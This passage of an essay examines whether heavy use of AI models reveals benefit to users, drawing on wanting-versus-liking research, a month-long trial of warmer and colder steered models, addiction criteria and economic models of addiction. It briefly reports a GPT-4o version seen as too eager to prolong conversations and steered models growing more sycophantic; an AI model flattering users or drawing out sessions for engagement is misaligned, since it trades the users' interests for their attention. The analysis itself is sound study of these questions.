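Kleinberg and colleagues had posts and videos in mind. On a feed the next item is already there, whereas an assistant normally stops after each reply and waits. The user has to think of something to say, which gives the deliberating part a chance to intervene after every message. So *p* is probably lower for typed requests than for a feed.

The model fits worst when the user is trying to finish a task. It treats items as independent and assumes that interest runs out as the session goes on, but the programmer may get nothing of value until her code runs. If each message leaves her 1 worse off and the working code is worth 30, she ends up 20 better off after finishing in ten messages, but 4 worse off if a limit stops her after four. If the assistant's mistakes stretch the same job to fifteen messages, she gains only 15, even though she didn't stay on impulse.

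Unprompted follow-up questions make an assistant much more like a feed. When a reply ends by offering to draft the email as well, or by asking how the conversation with the user's sister went, the user can carry on without having to think of what comes next, sometimes just by typing "yes". The GPT-4o version that OpenAI's staff thought too eager to prolong conversations was plausibly very moreish.

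Companionship fits the model in another way, because such conversations have no natural end. But a long evening of talk doesn't show which part of the user wants to continue. The lonely man might keep talking because his deliberating part is still interested, which would mean a high *q*. The woman might send the same number of messages because she finds the conversation moreish, which would mean a high *p*. In the model, content doesn't change in response to the person, but an assistant adapts to each user, so the same assistant could become more moreish for her and more interesting for him.

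Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a little extra data can help a platform learn what kind of content it has. For example, the developer of an assistant could remove follow-up questions for a random half of users and measure session length and return visits. Sessions should get shorter whether the questions mainly made conversations hard to break off or mainly offered useful help that users hadn't thought of, but return visits should rise in the first case and fall in the second. The comparison works only for users who decide deliberately to open the assistant. If the woman opens it at midnight out of habit, her return visits are no better evidence than the length of her sessions.

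## Wanting something and liking it

When the woman who can't cut back sends her twentieth message at one in the morning, the log records that she chose to send it, but not whether she was enjoying the conversation. Many economists have thought this gap unimportant because they believe people generally choose what they expect to enjoy. But psychologists have found ways to measure enjoyment separately from choice, and what people choose sometimes differs from what they enjoy.

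### Two meanings of utility

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two meanings of "utility". The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham used the word in 1789 to mean pleasure and pain, which the paper calls experienced utility. In modern economics, the utility of an outcome is the weight it carries in a person's decisions, which economists infer from choices. The paper calls this decision utility. Economists who gave up on measuring pleasure thought they lost little, because a rational person who wants pleasure will choose whatever gives the most of it.

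Kahneman and colleagues show how the two can differ by imagining a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is as likely to use one toaster as the other. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

People with ordinary memories make a milder version of this mistake. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 32 people twice put a hand in painfully cold water. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way but lasted another 30 seconds, while the experimenter secretly let the water warm to 15°C. The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus more, yet when people had to repeat one, 69% chose the long one.

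Participants in the cold-water experiment seem to have chosen by memory, which gave little weight to how long the pain lasted. In several studies, people's overall rating of an episode was close to the average of its most intense moment and its last. Most participants felt the pain ease during the long trial's extra half-minute, from an average of 8.5 on a 14-point scale to 4.4. If 8.5 was also the worst moment, the average is (8.5 + 8.5)/2 = 8.5 for the short trial and (8.5 + 4.4)/2 = 6.45 for the long one. Of the 21 people who felt the pain ease, 17 chose to repeat the long trial.

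Kahneman and colleagues propose a different way to add up an experience:

total utility = ∫ *v*(*u*(*t*)) d*t*

Here *u*(*t*) is how good or bad the person feels at time *t*, and *v* converts that feeling to a scale on which a neutral moment counts as zero. The formula follows from three assumptions: adding a neutral stretch to an episode leaves its total unchanged, improving any moment never makes the whole worse, and replacing one part with a better part makes the whole better. The long trial is worse by this standard.

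These findings are a problem for considered approval as well as for revealed preference, because a user who looks back on an evening with an assistant also relies on memory. A warm goodnight might improve her memory of two dull hours. However, the experiments used short, mostly unpleasant episodes in which people had nothing to do, so the same pattern may not apply to conversations. How the question is asked also matters. When the researchers described a long and a short trial side by side, people almost always chose the short one.

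People also make mistakes about experiences they haven't had yet. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) explain in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* that people underestimate how much they will get used to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about at the time.

Better information could correct all these mistakes. The man with amnesia would use the safe toaster if he left himself a note. Research on wanting raises the harder possibility that a person remembers the last session accurately, expects little from the next one, and feels drawn to it anyway.

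### Rats that liked sugar but did not seek it

In the 1980s, most neuroscientists thought dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Berridge (2018) recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he believed this too, until his own experiments on rats contradicted it.

Those experiments needed a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on what the rats chose to do. Human babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, and rats react in much the same way. Berridge and his colleagues therefore put sugar solution directly into rats' mouths and watched their faces.

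Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe rats that still liked sugar but no longer wanted it after a toxin destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the reward areas of their brains. The rats stopped eating and drinking voluntarily and pursued no other reward, but when sugar reached their tongues, they licked their lips as much as healthy rats did. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, so their expressions were not just a fixed reflex to sugar.

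Berridge's group also found that when they stimulated the same dopamine system with an electrode, rats ate eagerly but showed no more pleasure in the taste than before.

An economist who knew only what the dopamine-depleted rats chose would have concluded that sugar was worthless to them. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* warns that what an animal chooses and how much it voluntarily eats depend on motivation as well as pleasure, and that the two can change independently. Researchers can avoid this problem by placing a taste in the animal's mouth and observing its reaction, because the animal doesn't have to go and get the food.

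Berridge uses the term "incentive salience" for the motivation that depends on dopamine. It makes a reward, and anything associated with it, attract attention and seem worth approaching. It typically comes in bursts set off by a cue, such as the sight of food or a vivid thought of it. In rats with artificially raised dopamine, cues set off unusually strong bursts of seeking, which faded within about a minute of the cue disappearing even though dopamine remained high. Berridge distinguishes this from ordinary, deliberate wanting, in which a person has a goal and a belief about how to reach it. The two usually go together, but a smoker who has sincerely decided to quit may still feel a strong urge to smoke when someone nearby lights a cigarette.

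Evidence from people began to accumulate around 2000. According to Berridge, drugs that block dopamine reduced people's reported desire for more of a food or drug, but not their reported enjoyment of it. Raising dopamine did not reliably increase their pleasure either. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of research on the loss of pleasure, reaches the same conclusion about animals and people.

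The treatment of Parkinson's disease provides more worrying evidence. Patients lose dopamine, and without medication they are less likely than other people to develop addictions. But Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45% of those who take newer drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors may experience strong new urges, which sometimes turn into compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. Berridge writes that these patients don't seem to get more pleasure from the activities than they did before.

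### How choice can outlast enjoyment

Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on these findings in 1993. They argue that repeated, intermittent drug use can make a vulnerable person's dopamine system over-reactive to the drug and its cues, and that this change can last for years. The person then wants the drug more and more without enjoying it more.

Robinson and Berridge say the theory requires only that wanting grow out of proportion to liking, though critics have sometimes taken it to require that pleasure fall. They cite a ten-year study in which people who developed a drinking problem wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

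Some invented numbers illustrate the consequences for the revealed-preference objection. Suppose that in January an evening with the assistant gives the woman 6 units of pleasure, while reading a novel would give her 4. By June she is used to the assistant and gets only 3 units from it. But in both months, whenever her phone lights up, her desire to use the assistant has a strength of 7 and her desire to read the novel has a strength of 4. If she follows the stronger desire, she opens the assistant every night. Judged by revealed preference, her choices look equally good in both months, although by June she would enjoy the novel more.

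The objection's third premise, that continued choice is the best evidence of benefit, would then fail for her, and more experience might not help. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes "irrational wants", in which a person feels drawn to a reward far more than they expect to enjoy it. People with an addiction may know that the drug won't be very pleasant or worth what they give up for it, and still feel drawn to it. So the objection's second premise, that users learn what they get from an assistant, could be true of the woman without making her choices better evidence of benefit.

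A desire theorist of welfare might answer that getting what we want is good for us whether or not we enjoy it. But incentive salience is an odd kind of desire to base a theory of welfare on. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users felt nothing from either, and said both were worthless and that they were choosing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. It is hard to believe that their lives went better because they got more of something they didn't know they were choosing.

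Witt and Binder argue in *Disentangling motivational and experiential aspects of "utility"* that people find it hard to compare complicated options partly because a single measure of utility mixes motivation (wanting) with experience (liking).

### From rats and drugs to conversation

The evidence that dopamine drives wanting is strong, but most of the experiments that cleanly separate wanting from liking used animals, and researchers had to destroy brain cells, inject drugs or stimulate the brain. The results may not apply to a woman typing on her phone.

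Robinson and Berridge originally meant their theory to explain only drug addiction. They now think it also covers some people who gamble or binge-eat compulsively, whose brains react unusually strongly to cues for those activities. They suggest that these people may be especially vulnerable, since no drug has acted on their dopamine system. Most people who try drugs do not become addicted, and even for heroin, Robinson and Berridge cite an estimate of 25–40%. None of this research establishes that conversations with an assistant sensitise people's dopamine systems.

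Scientists also disagree about the theory. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out Rolls's view that the brain specifies a reward once, and that this accounts for both the effort to get it and the pleasure of receiving it. On this view, it would be wasteful for evolution to specify goals twice. This is a reason to expect wanting and liking to match in most ordinary situations, as Berridge accepts they do, but it doesn't explain the rats that enjoyed sugar and never sought it.

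A different criticism concerns how dopamine affects choice. *Putting desire on a budget* discusses experiments by John Salamone in which changes in dopamine did not affect which food animals preferred when food was free. Dopamine mattered only when the animals had to work for their preferred food, because it changed how much effort they would make. This could support the revealed-preference objection. An assistant takes one tap to open, so if dopamine mostly affects effort, choosing between an assistant and a novel on the bedside table might still reflect which one a person likes better.

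Researchers have changed which of two rewards an animal chooses. Robinson and Berridge describe rats that received brain stimulation whenever they took sugar, and then pursued only sugar and ignored cocaine. Rats that received the stimulation with cocaine did the reverse. With the same stimulation, rats even kept returning to touch a rod that gave them painful shocks, and climbed over a barrier to reach it. The stimulation didn't make the rewards more pleasant or the shocks less painful. These results show that animals can pursue something they don't like at all, but under conditions far more extreme than anything in an app. To find out how often people's choices differ from what they like when they use AI, researchers have to measure both in the same users over time.

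### A month with warmer and colder models

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues did this in a trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (December 2025). The 2,028 participants were British adults, chosen to match the national population in age, gender and race. They talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

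Each participant used one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model made by Meta. The researchers made the versions with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it processes text. Adding the vector made the model more relationship-seeking, so that it joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had its own experiences and showed interest in getting to know the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The vector's strength was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0 left the model unchanged. Most of the results compare the two warm versions with the two cold ones.

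Users can't talk the model out of a manner set by a steering vector, which is an advantage over written instructions. But the warmer the model became, the more sycophantic it was in separate tests, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of friendliness from those of flattery.

The researchers randomly assigned which version each person got, whether they discussed emotional and personal subjects or debated British policy, and whether the model remembered their earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and then answered a survey about a month later.

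| What participants reported (0–100) | Warm versions compared with cold | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 points higher | The lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No significant difference | Stable |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points higher | Rose, slightly faster with warm versions |
| Feeling understood by the model | 10.3 points higher | Fell, slightly faster with warm versions |

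People who used the warm versions also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points. A single session had no such effect. The trial raises the question of whether assistants change what people later want. Liking for the warm versions became less of a reason to choose them, but sadness at parting and interest in future companionship suggested that people still wanted them. Kirk and colleagues see this as early evidence that wanting and liking can separate.

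#### Where the lead went

The warm versions' lead over the cold ones fell from 11 points to 4, and people growing tired of the warm versions accounts for a little less than half of that fall. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Over twenty sessions, the warm versions lost only about three points out of a hundred. On the last day, someone who cared only about how engaging the model was would still, on average, have done better with a warm version.

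People found the moderately warm setting, 0.5, most appealing and liked the warmest version less. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and estimated that the typical 2025 model was about as warm as a setting of 0.28.

These results partly support trusting users to learn. Participants changed their minds as they gained experience, and some came to like a formal model more than they had at first. But a developer who compares versions after one conversation will see a lead almost three times as large as the one that remains after twenty. Choices users make before the novelty wears off are poor evidence of how much they will like a model later.

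Helpfulness ratings, by contrast, were no higher for the warm versions than for the cold ones, and they stayed steady for a month. If people still find a tool useful as its appeal fades, the programmer's daily return to her assistant is better evidence of benefit than a companion's popularity is. This supports the objection for practical tasks, but only indirectly, because participants were debating policy or talking about their lives, not writing code. Helpfulness ratings for the emotional conversations also declined over the month, and averaged 4.3 points lower than those for the political ones.

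#### Sadness at parting and the 23%

The researchers then sorted participants by whether their wanting and liking had risen or fallen over the month:

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting fell** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues regard the 23.0% of people whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signs of dependency. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one. The published odds ratio of 1.28 implies that about 25% of people with warm versions showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of people with cold ones, so most of the cases among people with warm versions would probably have occurred with a cold version too. Among people who discussed emotional subjects with a warm version, which is closest to what the lonely man does, there was one additional case for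 every 11 compared with people who debated policy with a cold version.

Wanting rose in 68.2% of participants and liking fell in 41.1%. If the two had moved independently, about 28% of participants would have shown both changes (0.682 × 0.411), but only 23.0% did. So wanting and liking tended to move together in this trial, as they do in Rolls's theory and in Berridge's account of normal life.

Sorting people only by the direction of change also creates problems. Someone whose liking fell by half a point counts as a case, while someone whose wanting rose sharply and whose liking rose slightly does not. Yet the second person better fits Robinson and Berridge's theory, which doesn't require liking to fall. The drinkers in the ten-year study, whose liking stayed stable, could have been classified either way by chance.

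A larger difficulty is how the trial measured wanting. Each week, participants rated their agreement with a statement that they felt sad their conversations with the AI were finished. Sadness at the end of something is a conscious feeling about losing it, whereas incentive salience is a cue-triggered pull towards a reward, which people may not notice. A person can be sad on the last day of a good holiday without craving another one. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model, and the rise occurred with every version of the model. We would also expect this pattern if they had simply come to value the conversations.

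Kirk and colleagues did include one measure of behaviour. At the end of the month they told participants that the servers would be shut down, and asked whether they wanted to say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. The researchers paid a fixed amount, so people who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra pay. The 44% who did so had reported much more sadness than the rest. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session, although people had not been randomly divided between the two trials. But on average, warm and cold versions of the AI led to similar rates of goodbyes, partly because the rate for the coldest version was surprisingly high. It is hard to say what a goodbye measures, since many people also say please and thank you to machines.

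The trial's most important limitation for the revealed-preference objection is that participants didn't choose how much to use the AI. The researchers set the schedule and paid people £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing each week. Participants who were bored by the second week had a reason to carry on, whereas ordinary users might have left. Those who wanted to talk until one in the morning couldn't do so within the study. The trial shows that sadness and enjoyment can move in opposite directions, but not that people's choices follow the sadness. In a better test, people would use a model as much as they liked for several months, and researchers would ask them on random evenings how much they were enjoying it. If people kept using it as much while enjoying it less, and other evidence ruled out a practical reason to continue, their choices would be weak evidence that it benefited them.

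#### No detectable effect on health

Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being before and after the month, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. Compared with the cold versions, the warm versions had no detectable effect on either score. The estimated difference was zero standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

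These estimates are fairly precise, and they are evidence against a warmer model either helping or harming its users much over a month. The warm versions lifted people's moods slightly more during a conversation, by 2.5 points, but this effect shrank with repetition. Because both groups talked to an AI every weekday, the comparison measures the effect of warmth and doesn't measure whether the conversations were better than no conversations.

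The second trial gives a rough answer to that. People who discussed emotional subjects for a month had about the same emotional health afterward as people who had only one session. Those who debated policy did slightly better than the single-session group, by 0.09 standard deviations. If that difference is real, talking about feelings did no direct harm but took time that people could have spent on something more beneficial, such as debating policy. Since people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, the difference may have another cause.

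A month of ten-minute conversations is also far less use than the lonely man's three hours a night. Longer and heavier use might cause harm that this trial could not have detected, or benefits that take longer to appear. Whether use like his, or the woman's, counts as an addiction depends on clinical criteria that the trial did not apply.

### Effort that people value but do not enjoy

If people can choose things they don't enjoy, a developer could make enjoyment the target instead, by asking users at random moments how they feel and training the assistant to raise the average. For the woman at one in the morning, this would probably work better than counting messages, but it would be a bad way to help a student who wants to learn to write.

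Suppose a user can write an essay himself, which takes ten frustrating hours, or have the assistant write it in a few pleasant minutes. He doesn't enjoy working out what he thinks or cutting his favourite paragraph. He would enjoy using the assistant more, and he is also drawn to it because it is easier. But after deliberating, he may want to become someone who can make an argument, and think that the frustration was worth it.

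A hedonist can say that we have left out later pleasure. If being able to write brings him satisfaction for years, the ten hours may increase his total pleasure, and the formula above would include all of it. This is a good reply when effort leads to enjoyment later. It also shows why a developer can't rely on ratings of single sessions. *Back to Kahneman* argues that we can judge a slice of life by its own experienced utility only if it is independent of the other slices it is combined with, and that such slices may be hard to find. Ten hours spent learning to write are not independent of what comes afterwards.

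But some efforts bring less pleasure than an easier alternative would have, even in the long run. A woman might spend her evenings for six years translating her grandfather's letters from a language she finds difficult. The work is slow, many of the letters upset her, and when she finishes she feels more relief than joy. Suppose she would have had more pleasure, both during those years and since, if she had watched television instead. She can know this and still think her life has gone better because she did the work. A hedonist has to say that she is wrong, or that she made her own life worse to benefit somebody else. On an objective-list theory, she benefited from the knowledge and the achievement, and on the desire theory, she benefited by getting something she had wanted for a long time and on reflection.

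Kahneman and colleagues say that experienced utility is the right measure only where "a separate value judgment" makes it relevant, and that this is true of some human outcomes but not all. Physical pain is an easy case, because people rarely value a minute of cold water for its own sake. Conversations with an assistant are more mixed. For someone who wants to relax after work, how pleasant the conversation feels may be most of what matters. For the translator, an assistant that asked her to try each sentence before showing its own version might get lower ratings every evening and still serve her better.

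Frustration isn't a sign of quality, though. An assistant can also be unpleasant because it misunderstands the letters, and she would gain nothing from putting up with that. Her ratings would look much the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a developer would need to know what she was trying to do and whether she was getting closer to it.

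## When heavy use counts as addiction

The first premise of the revealed-preference objection is that heavy users of an assistant could easily stop or switch. That premise would be hard to defend for someone with an addiction. Psychiatrists have no official diagnosis of addiction to AI, so anyone who wants to identify addicted users must borrow criteria written for drugs, gambling or video games.

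### What the manuals require

American psychiatrists rely on the DSM-5, the fifth edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*. For alcohol and other drugs, its diagnosis is substance use disorder, which has eleven criteria. A textbook from Ohio State sorts them into four groups:

| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Impaired control | Using more, or for longer, than intended; wanting or trying to cut down without success; spending a great deal of time getting the substance, using it or recovering from it; craving |
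| Social impairment | Failing in major duties at work, school or home; continuing despite trouble with other people; giving up important activities |
| Risky use | Using repeatedly where it is physically dangerous; continuing despite a health problem that the substance probably causes or worsens |
| Physical signs | Tolerance (needing more for the same effect); withdrawal |

Macmillan's *DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria for Substance Use Disorders* requires a pattern of use that leads to "clinically significant impairment or distress" and meets at least two of these criteria within 12 months. Two or three criteria make the disorder mild, four or five moderate, and six or more severe.

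Gambling disorder is the only condition in the same chapter that involves no substance. *Current Status of Internet Gaming Disorder (IGD) in Japan* quotes the manual's reason for including it, which is that gambling activates "reward systems similar to those activated by drugs of abuse". A diagnosis requires four of nine signs within a year. Some resemble the criteria for drug disorders, such as needing to bet larger sums or repeatedly failing to cut down, while others are specific to gambling, such as going back another day to recover losses.

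The World Health Organization's own manual, the ICD-11, includes gaming disorder. WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines it by impaired control over gaming, giving gaming increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and continuing or escalating despite negative consequences. A patient must show all three. The pattern must also significantly impair the person's family life, work, education or another important area, and should normally have lasted at least 12 months. According to WHO, studies suggest that only a small proportion of players have the disorder.

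None of these definitions sets a number of hours. Time appears only in the third criterion for substances, which can't support a diagnosis without a second criterion and some impairment or distress. The ICD-11 is stricter still. *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* explains that the classification leaves out signs such as tolerance and relies on impairment to separate very keen players from those with a disorder. The DSM-5's proposed criteria for internet gaming did not do this reliably. In one study, the brains of players who met those criteria did not differ significantly from those of regular players.

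### Two people at five hours a day

Suppose that the programmer and the woman who can't cut back each spend five hours a day with an assistant.

The programmer might meet the time criterion. She also gets irritable when the service goes down, and a strict reader might count that as withdrawal, which would bring her to the two criteria needed for a mild disorder. But her use causes her no significant impairment or distress, so she still wouldn't qualify. She also has none of the three ICD-11 features. She uses the assistant throughout her working day because she is paid to write code, and she closes it when she goes home.

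The woman uses the assistant for longer than she intends, has tried several times to cut down, and spends a great deal of time on it. She meets three of the DSM-5's criteria, enough for a mild disorder if the pattern distresses her sufficiently. The ICD-11 requires more. If she is tired but still does her job well and sees her friends, she has impaired control but neither of the other two features. Now suppose that she spends the same number of hours on the assistant but has left her choir to have more evenings with it, has had two warnings for lateness in a year, and carries on regardless. She would then fit the whole definition.

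A developer therefore can't diagnose anyone from session lengths. Its logs might contain some evidence of impaired control, such as a lock that a user sets every noon and removes every midnight, but they won't contain her employer's warnings. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* also notes that people with similar amounts of use may be casually enjoying the chatbot or relying on it to manage their emotions.

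### Addiction as a rational choice

A defender of revealed preference could accept that the woman is addicted and still argue that her choices are good evidence of what is best for her. They could cite *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, in which the economists Becker and Murphy (1988) claim that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that people plan ahead and their underlying preferences stay the same.

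In their model, a person's utility at any moment is *u*(*y*, *c*, *S*), where *c* is current use of the addictive good, *y* is everything else the person consumes, and *S* is a stock built up by past use. In its simplest form, the stock changes at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = *c* − δ*S*,

so use adds to it and its effects fade at the rate δ. The person chooses a path of use that maximises utility over a lifetime, with later utility discounted at a rate σ. The full price of an hour's use is then its price in money plus the value of whatever it does to the person's future.

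When an addiction is harmful, a larger stock has two effects. It lowers the utility the person gets from any given amount of use, which is a form of tolerance, and it makes additional use more valuable. Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted if using more now leads them to use more later. This happens when

(σ + 2δ) α_cS > −α_SS.

Here α_cS measures how much the stock raises the value of additional use, and −α_SS measures how quickly the harm from each addition grows as the stock rises. Impatient people (high σ) are more easily addicted to harmful things because future harm adds less to the full price.

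A simplified example shows how this could describe the woman. Suppose that a year with the assistant gives her a habit the following year, and a year without it removes the habit. Her utility each year is:

| | Year without the assistant | Year with it |
|---|---|---|
| No habit | 50 | 60 |
| Habit | 20 | 47 |

She values each year at 80% of the one before. Never starting is worth 50/(1 − 0.8) = 250 to her. Starting and carrying on is worth 60 + 0.8 × 47/(1 − 0.8) = 248, so she doesn't start. Then her partner leaves, and for that year the assistant would be worth 70. Starting is now worth 258, so she starts. A year later the crisis has passed, but she has the habit. Carrying on is worth 235 and stopping is worth 20 + 0.8 × 250 = 220, so she carries on. She now gets 47 a year instead of the 50 she would get if she had never started, and she may sincerely envy people who never did. In the model,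 she has made no mistake. Becker and Murphy expect divorce and unemployment to set off addictions.

If this is right, the objection's first premise is false for her, because she would lose 27 in the first year by stopping. The third premise still holds, because carrying on is the best option she has left. But her choice then shows only that the assistant is good for her *given the habit*. Someone judging the developer would also want to know whether she is better off than if she had never opened it, which her choice doesn't show.

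Becker and Murphy also use "addiction" much more broadly than psychiatrists do. They count work, music and religion as addictive for some people, and they allow that an addiction can be beneficial. The programmer may well be addicted in their sense, since the assistant becomes more useful to her the more she works with it. Their idea of rationality is also weak. A person can discount the future as steeply as she likes, and even ignoring all future effects counts as "rational". Showing that a choice is rational in this sense therefore does not show that it makes her life go better.

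Her attempts to stop are the hardest thing to explain with the model. Someone whose plans are consistent will carry out a decision to quit unless something changes. The woman's decisions to cut back never last a week. Present bias is a simpler explanation for this than new troubles upsetting her plans every time.

### Stopping when the price rises

The economist Bryan Caplan defends a bolder view, which he takes from Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who thought mental illness was a myth. Caplan separates what people can't do from what they don't want to do. A man with a broken leg can't run a race, whatever anyone offers him, but a heavy drinker would put down the glass if someone held a gun to his head. Caplan argues that if a change in incentives changes the behaviour, the drinker was able to stop but preferred to drink, though the preference was perhaps unusual and destructive. The woman would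 probably go a month without her assistant for $5,000, so by this test she too is doing what she prefers.

People with addictions respond to prices. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, estimated that higher cigarette prices would reduce smoking, and that in the long run more addicted smokers would respond more than less addicted ones. This is good evidence that addicts don't simply act automatically.

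In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, the economists Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi found that earlier support for Becker and Murphy's model was very fragile, and devised a better test. They looked at the months after an American state had passed a cigarette tax increase but before it took effect. Smokers cut down before the price rose, which suggests that they look ahead, as Becker and Murphy said, but is much weaker evidence that they are choosing well.

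But Gruber and Köszegi also showed that smokers with present bias, who plan to quit and then put it off, could behave in the same way. Both kinds of smoker look ahead and respond to prices, but they differ in how smoking affects them by their own earlier standards. If smokers' plans are consistent, a government should tax cigarettes only for the harm they do to others, but if the plans are inconsistent, there is a case for also taxing the harm smokers do to their later selves. Gruber and Köszegi estimated that this would add at least a dollar a pack to the tax.

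Bernheim and Rangel gave a different account of addiction in a 2004 model. In it, a person usually weighs their options, but a cue can trigger a "hot" state in which they use the drug whatever the consequences. Past use makes this more likely. The person knows this can happen, so they try to avoid cues.

Suppose the woman keeps her phone by the bed, and on 18 nights a month a notification puts her in the hot state. Her provider then starts charging $20 a session. The charge makes no difference to her in the hot state, but in the afternoon, when she is thinking clearly, it gives her a reason to leave the phone in the kitchen. Her sessions fall to three a month. By Caplan's test, she had preferred all 18 sessions, even though the charge never changed her mind at the moment of use. Her complete indifference to price in the hot state is a simplification, and a chatbot's notifications may not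 act on people as cocaine does. The example only shows that a fall in use after a price rise can have more than one explanation.

Caplan's test also targets a claim that the manuals don't make. Their criteria include impaired control and failed attempts to cut down, and a person can meet both and still stop at gunpoint. The objection's first premise depends on whether stopping leaves the user much worse off than losing the benefits alone would. If she would stop only at gunpoint or for $5,000, we know that stopping would be a large loss to her, but not how much of that loss is the benefits themselves.

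### People who pay to limit themselves

A better test is whether people want limits on their own future choices. In Becker and Murphy's model, such limits are useless because a person with consistent plans gains nothing by removing options. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) offered such limits to phone users. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

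One randomly chosen group could set daily limits for each app. Changes took effect only the next day, and in most cases users couldn't override a limit once they reached it. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. The group's use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to have the feature for three weeks.

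In a separate randomisation, some participants earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their phone use over three weeks. They reduced it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Because they responded to the payment, Caplan's test would count their earlier use as a preference. But when participants compared this bonus with a fixed payment, 24% valued the bonus more because it would push them to use their phones less, which suggests that they were not content with their use.

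The bonus also tested whether people plan for their habits. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, those who had received them still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. So use was habit-forming, as Becker and Murphy's model requires, and participants predicted this effect accurately. They also knew about the bonus three weeks before it began. Under the model, they would have started cutting down immediately, to enter the paid weeks with a weaker habit. They cut down in advance by only about 12% as much as the model predicted, and possibly not at all, which makes them less forward-looking in this respect than Gruber and Köszegi's smokers.

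Allcott and colleagues then used a model to estimate how much less people would use the apps if they had no self-control problems. The 22-minute fall is the direct effect of the limits, but the reduction grows over time because using less today also weakens tomorrow's habit. They estimate a long-run reduction of 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

That figure depends on several assumptions, including a straight-line relation between price and use. It also treats the choice people make in advance as the right one, which Infante and colleagues would dispute. Participants volunteered for the study, and the surveys guided them in setting limits that matched their ideal screen time, which probably made the limits more effective. It seems unlikely that people would put up with being locked out of their apps for 12 weeks only to please the researchers.

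There is some evidence that they were right to want less. The people who earned the bonus scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being, mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

The experiment also partly supports the objection, since about two-thirds of the use would have remained without any self-control problem. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in *Digital addiction* that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A developer who treated every user as 31% addicted would therefore be wrong about most of them. Developers also can't simply apply that percentage to assistants, because people use assistants for work much more than they use Instagram for work. To find the equivalent figure, a developer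 could offer the same kind of lock to a random half of its users and see who sets it and who keeps it.

### What studies of chatbot users have found

Much of the research on chatbots has started with the idea of addiction and looked for signs of it. A critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, compared what studies had measured with the psychological definitions of attachment and addiction. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that the review covered 12 studies of social robots and chatbots, two of them preprints. The studies did not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

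To meet the definition of attachment, a person must want to stay close to the other, turn to them in distress, explore the world more confidently because of them, and suffer when they part. Someone can like a chatbot and talk to it every day without meeting this definition. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance isn't automatically a disorder either. In one of the 12 studies, a survey of students using the companion app Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt at least moderate support from the app. Those figures are compatible both with dependence and with lonely people finding something that helps.

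The review found no proof of addiction to AI in 12 studies, which is a good reason to doubt confident statements about it, but the review can't show that such addiction is rare. The set of studies was small and not exhaustive, and the reviewers had to check and reconstruct it because the records of the original search had not survived.

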